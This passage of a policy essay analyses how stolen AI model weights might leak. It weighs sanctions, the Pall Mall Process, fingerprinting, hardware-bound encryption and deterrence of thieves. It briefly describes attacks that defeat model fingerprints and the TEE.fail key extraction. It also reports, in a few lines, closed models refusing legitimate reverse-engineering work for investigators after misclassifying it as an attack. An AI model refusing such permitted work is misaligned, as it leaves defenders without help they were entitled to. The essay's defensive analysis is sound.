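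The evidence that such measures would stop a state is weak. No developer has publicly shown that its defences can withstand a top-priority state operation, and RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights. A developer's suppliers may also be easier to attack than the developer. The conference talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the fighter's intellectual property, and Chinese hackers obtained many of the plans by breaking into less secure companies on the project and using that access to reach others.

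Theft prevention also does nothing about copies already outside the developer's control. If two states have stolen the model, the developer's improved security can't reduce either state's leak rate.

### Making resale harder

The American sanctions on Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought Peter Williams's stolen exploits, are meant to make resale harder. They can deter banks, foreign customers and would-be sellers at Western contractors. But they came after the broker had sold the tools to at least one buyer, and there is no public evidence that they have reduced later sales. A broker that sells mainly to the Russian government may manage without Western banks.

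Governments also have to identify resellers before they can sanction them. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* report explains that brokers and resellers are usually known only to their private clients, which makes them hard to regulate. Even after a firm is sanctioned, it can continue under another name.

Bunn suggests that police and intelligence agencies disrupt the nuclear black market by posing as buyers and sellers, and by offering rewards and anonymous tip lines. Stings catch some traders and make the rest fear the next customer is an agent. In the known cases of stolen bomb material, thieves had great trouble finding a real buyer, although Bunn warns that those who succeeded may never have been caught.

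Rewards have a loose precedent in the software trade. The intended buyer of NSO Group's stolen spyware informed the company, and the sale failed. But a seller of model weights, unlike a seller of uranium, can let a buyer test the model over a network before handing over any files, so the buyer has less reason to fear being cheated. Stings would probably deter a contractor's employee more than they would deter a proxy that already has trusted customers.

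### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought such tools or services.

*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) includes measures that could reduce both transfers and leaks. It says governments should license exports only when the tools are going to a specific end user for a defined, lawful purpose and there is no concern that they will be passed on. Governments should also encourage agencies and companies to secure their networks against "unintended dissemination" and consider controls on researchers who work for them under contract. They should try to stop former officials from using their hacking skills irresponsibly. For those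 who carry out, assist or profit from misuse, the code suggests prosecution and financial or travel restrictions.

Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*, a Greek news report, says the guidelines call for contracts that forbid customers to resell or transfer spyware without approval. Such a clause would cover resale by customers, unlike Operation Zero's promise to sell only outside NATO. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, adds that companies should restrict access with technical controls such as encryption and continuously check who can use their tools.

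Both documents are voluntary. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 27 countries have signed the code for states, but only 14 of the 43 governments at the November conference endorsed the guidelines for companies. The 14 include the United States, Germany and Japan, but not Russia or China. The guidelines set no penalty for companies that ignore them, so any pressure has to come from the governments that buy the tools and license exports. Some participants have also complained that Britain and France want to restrict other countries' access while promoting their own spyware industries.

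It is too early to say whether the agreements work. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American research organisation, told Starks that governments are acting individually but have no clear way to report or track what they do. She thought the process would need to show results soon to keep its support. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, expresses doubt that governments can reshape the open market without driving some of it underground. It also calls for the process to cover tools that states develop for themselves.

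That omission matters even more for stolen weights. The agreements cover commercial products built for breaking into computers, but a general-purpose AI model stolen by an intelligence service is not for sale and was not built mainly for hacking. A contractor that sells a hacking service based on the model might fall within the rules, but the state that supplied the weights would not. If the thief agreed to withhold copies from two of the four proxies, the four-month risk in the example would fall from 43 to 30 per cent. Nothing in the process so far suggests that a state willing to steal the weights would accept such a limit.

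Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told Starks that civil society groups had also asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let a vendor disable its tool after a sale. Vendors can build these into spyware that has to contact their servers, but a holder can run a plain file of model weights on machines with no outside connection.

### Tracing a release to its holder

A holder has more reason to prevent a leak if it expects others to trace the leak back to it. The secret phrase that Banerjee proposes would be the same in every copy, so identifying the holder that leaked requires giving each copy a different *fingerprint*, a hidden set of marks.

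In principle, very few marks are enough. Four marks that can each take two forms have 16 combinations, more than enough for ten holders. A leaker will try to remove them, though, so it is safer to use many. Suppose each copy has 40 such marks, chosen at random, and the leaker erases half of them. The chance that a particular innocent holder's fingerprint matches all 20 that remain is

(1/2)²⁰,

or about one in a million.

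Two holders can do better by comparing their copies. The copies will differ in about 20 of the 40 places, and the holders can pick between the two versions at random in each, but they can't see the marks they have in common. The mixed copy will therefore match each of them in about 30 places and an innocent holder in about 20. Roughly one innocent holder in 900 would match in 30 or more places by chance, so the evidence against the pair is no longer overwhelming but is still useful.

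In real models, marks in the last digits of the weights disappear if someone compresses the file by rounding those digits off. Developers can instead train each copy to give unusual answers to secret questions. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs without noticeably reducing its quality, and many of the pairs survived ordinary further training. But *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes attacks that defeated ten published fingerprinting schemes and left the models useful. A criminal group might not bother with such attacks, but a state or a competent contractor could probably carry them out.

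The Miqu leak is the closest real example. Mistral's head blamed an employee of a customer, but he did not say whether the watermark in the leaked model had identified that customer. A copy can also have accidental fingerprints, such as the Russian comments that helped link the leaked copy of DarkSword to one of its known users. A contractor that has retrained stolen weights for its own work will also have a version that differs from everyone else's.

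After a theft by a state, however, only the state can put separate marks in the copies it hands out. It might do so to punish a contractor that leaked, but it would have little reason to share its findings with outsiders. The marks would also be evidence that it had distributed the weights. And any holder that learned another's mark could plant it to shift the blame.

Tracing affects only leaks that a holder could have prevented or chose to make. If it cut every holder's hazard by a quarter, the combined four-month risk for all ten holders would fall from 43 to 34 per cent. Tracing would not deter a hacktivist group that wanted credit for the release.

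### Holding the first thief answerable

Governments could also announce that they will hold the original thief responsible for any later release, even one by someone else. Specialists in nuclear terrorism have debated a similar policy for states that lose bomb material through carelessness.

In *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror: A Negligence Doctrine* (2005), Anders Corr argued for threatening such states with retaliation so that they would guard their material better. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the 1994 US nuclear agreement with North Korea, proposed a related policy of "expanded deterrence" in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2006). It would threaten a state whose material reached terrorists, even if its government had not meant to supply them. Both men thought that terrorists willing to die were hard to deter, but that governments had something to lose.

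The case for deterring deliberate transfers is stronger. Bunn considers a state very unlikely to give terrorists a bomb, since it would lose control of the weapon and risk overwhelming retaliation if anyone traced it. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press tested whether a state could expect to remain anonymous. They found that investigators had identified the perpetrators of about three-quarters of terrorist attacks that killed at least 100 people, and of 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or the territory of a major ally. They also argued that few terrorist groups have state sponsors, and those that do usually have only one, so an investigator who knows the group has few states to suspect.

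This evidence gives less support to the threat against careless states. A government can choose not to hand over a bomb, but it can't ensure that no guard will ever take a bribe. At most, the threat could lead it to spend more on security. It may also doubt the threat, because few people would expect the United States to attack Russia over a theft that Russia's government had tried to prevent.

The threat could also make matters worse, because a government that expects punishment has a reason to hide a theft and refuse help. Other countries need that government to raise the alarm quickly and help find the material. A smaller penalty for a prompt report would reduce this problem but would also weaken the threat.

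This policy has two advantages when applied to stolen weights: a threat of sanctions or expelling diplomats is more believable than a threat of a nuclear strike, and the state has already done something wrong by stealing the model. But a theft may go unnoticed for years, and several states may have stolen the same model. The thief could also claim that the public copy came from another thief or from the developer itself.

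The person who releases stolen hacking tools can be hard to find. Of the six leaks from states and spyware vendors used to calculate the historical leak rates, only Vault 7 led to the conviction of the person who took the files. The tools' original owner was much easier to identify than the person who released them. A policy that punishes the first thief requires proof of the original theft, but not the identity of the last holder or the person who posted the files.

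If the policy worked, it might mainly reduce the number of holders. A state that expected to be penalised for its proxies' mistakes could refuse to give them copies, which would cut the four-month risk in the example from 43 to 16 per cent. It could also keep the model on its own servers and let others use it there. No state has yet faced such a penalty for a leak of stolen weights, so there is no direct evidence that the threat would change anyone's behaviour.

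Deterrence also fails when a government has little left to lose. Bunn recalls that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies expected Iraq to sponsor an unconventional attack only if its government faced imminent collapse or wanted revenge for an invasion. A state that is losing a war might publish stolen weights for the same reasons, despite any penalties its enemies had announced.

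### Weights that run only on approved hardware

A developer can encrypt its weights so that a copied file is useless alone. The key stays in a protected part of approved chips. Before a key server releases the key to a chip, the chip must prove that it is genuine and running approved software, a step called attestation. The chip then decrypts the weights internally, without exposing them to the rest of the machine. Someone with only the encrypted file is therefore not a holder.

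Commercial chips already offer much of this as confidential computing, but physical attacks can break it. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 to watch data pass between processors and their memory. They extracted attestation keys from systems with Intel and AMD processors and showed that the attack could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which would be difficult to get at a well-guarded data centre but easy for a state that owns the hardware.

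Attackers can also get in through software flaws, as in the breach at NEAR AI. Researchers who retrain or study the model may need the weights in ordinary form, which an insider could copy.

A related approach makes the model itself depend on a secret key. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) describes image classifiers trained to be much less accurate without a key stored in the chip. These models were tiny by present standards. A state that had stolen a frontier model protected this way might be able to repair the damage by retraining it, given plenty of computing power and some suitable training data.

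The protection works best before the first theft succeeds. If four out of five thieves got only encrypted files that they couldn't use, the risk would fall by four-fifths. But once a thief has the unencrypted weights, it can pass them to contractors, clients and proxies, and every later copy will run without an approved chip. The thief could encrypt the copies it hands out and tie them to its own approved machines, but it would have to trust that no recipient could break that protection as it had broken the original.

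### Preparing for a release

Defenders can also reduce the harm a leaked model does. A developer with a powerful hacking model can use it to find flaws in widely used software and have them fixed before anyone else can exploit them with a similar model. RAND lists planning for the aftermath of a theft as an important part of AI security, but does not cover it in its report.

The time available to prepare for a leak depends on how many holders there are. With the original inputs, the chance of a leak reaches one half after about five months for all ten holders, two years for the state and its contractors, and 23 years for the state alone. If defenders needed three months to prepare, there would be a 34 per cent chance that one of the ten holders leaked the weights first. Measures that only delay a release are therefore worth more if defenders use the extra time to prepare.

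Defenders can't start specific preparations until they know about the theft. Trenchant didn't learn that its exploits were missing until two and a half years after Williams first contacted the broker. If a developer took that long to discover a theft, and the thief had shared the weights with the full group at once, there would be a 98 per cent chance that the weights were already public by then.

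The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, so a patch was available before the exploit was released. WannaCry still spread among computers whose owners had not installed the patch. A leaked model could find flaws in many products at once, so defenders would have to issue more patches and get people to install them faster.

Defenders may need models as capable as the attacker's. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company investigated with open-weight models because leading closed models had refused to help with reverse engineering. Their safeguards had misclassified the work as an attack. Giving trusted defenders access to closed models without those refusals would help, but each additional person with access could misuse it.

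Better software defences would do little to stop a leaked model from helping people develop biological weapons. A developer that runs its own model can at least watch for such misuse. CBS News describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of these weapons. Nobody could close an account on a leaked model, so protection would have to come from other measures, such as companies checking orders for synthetic DNA or faster detection of outbreaks. These measures take years to build, but they also help against misuse of open-weight models and against diseases that nobody released on purpose.
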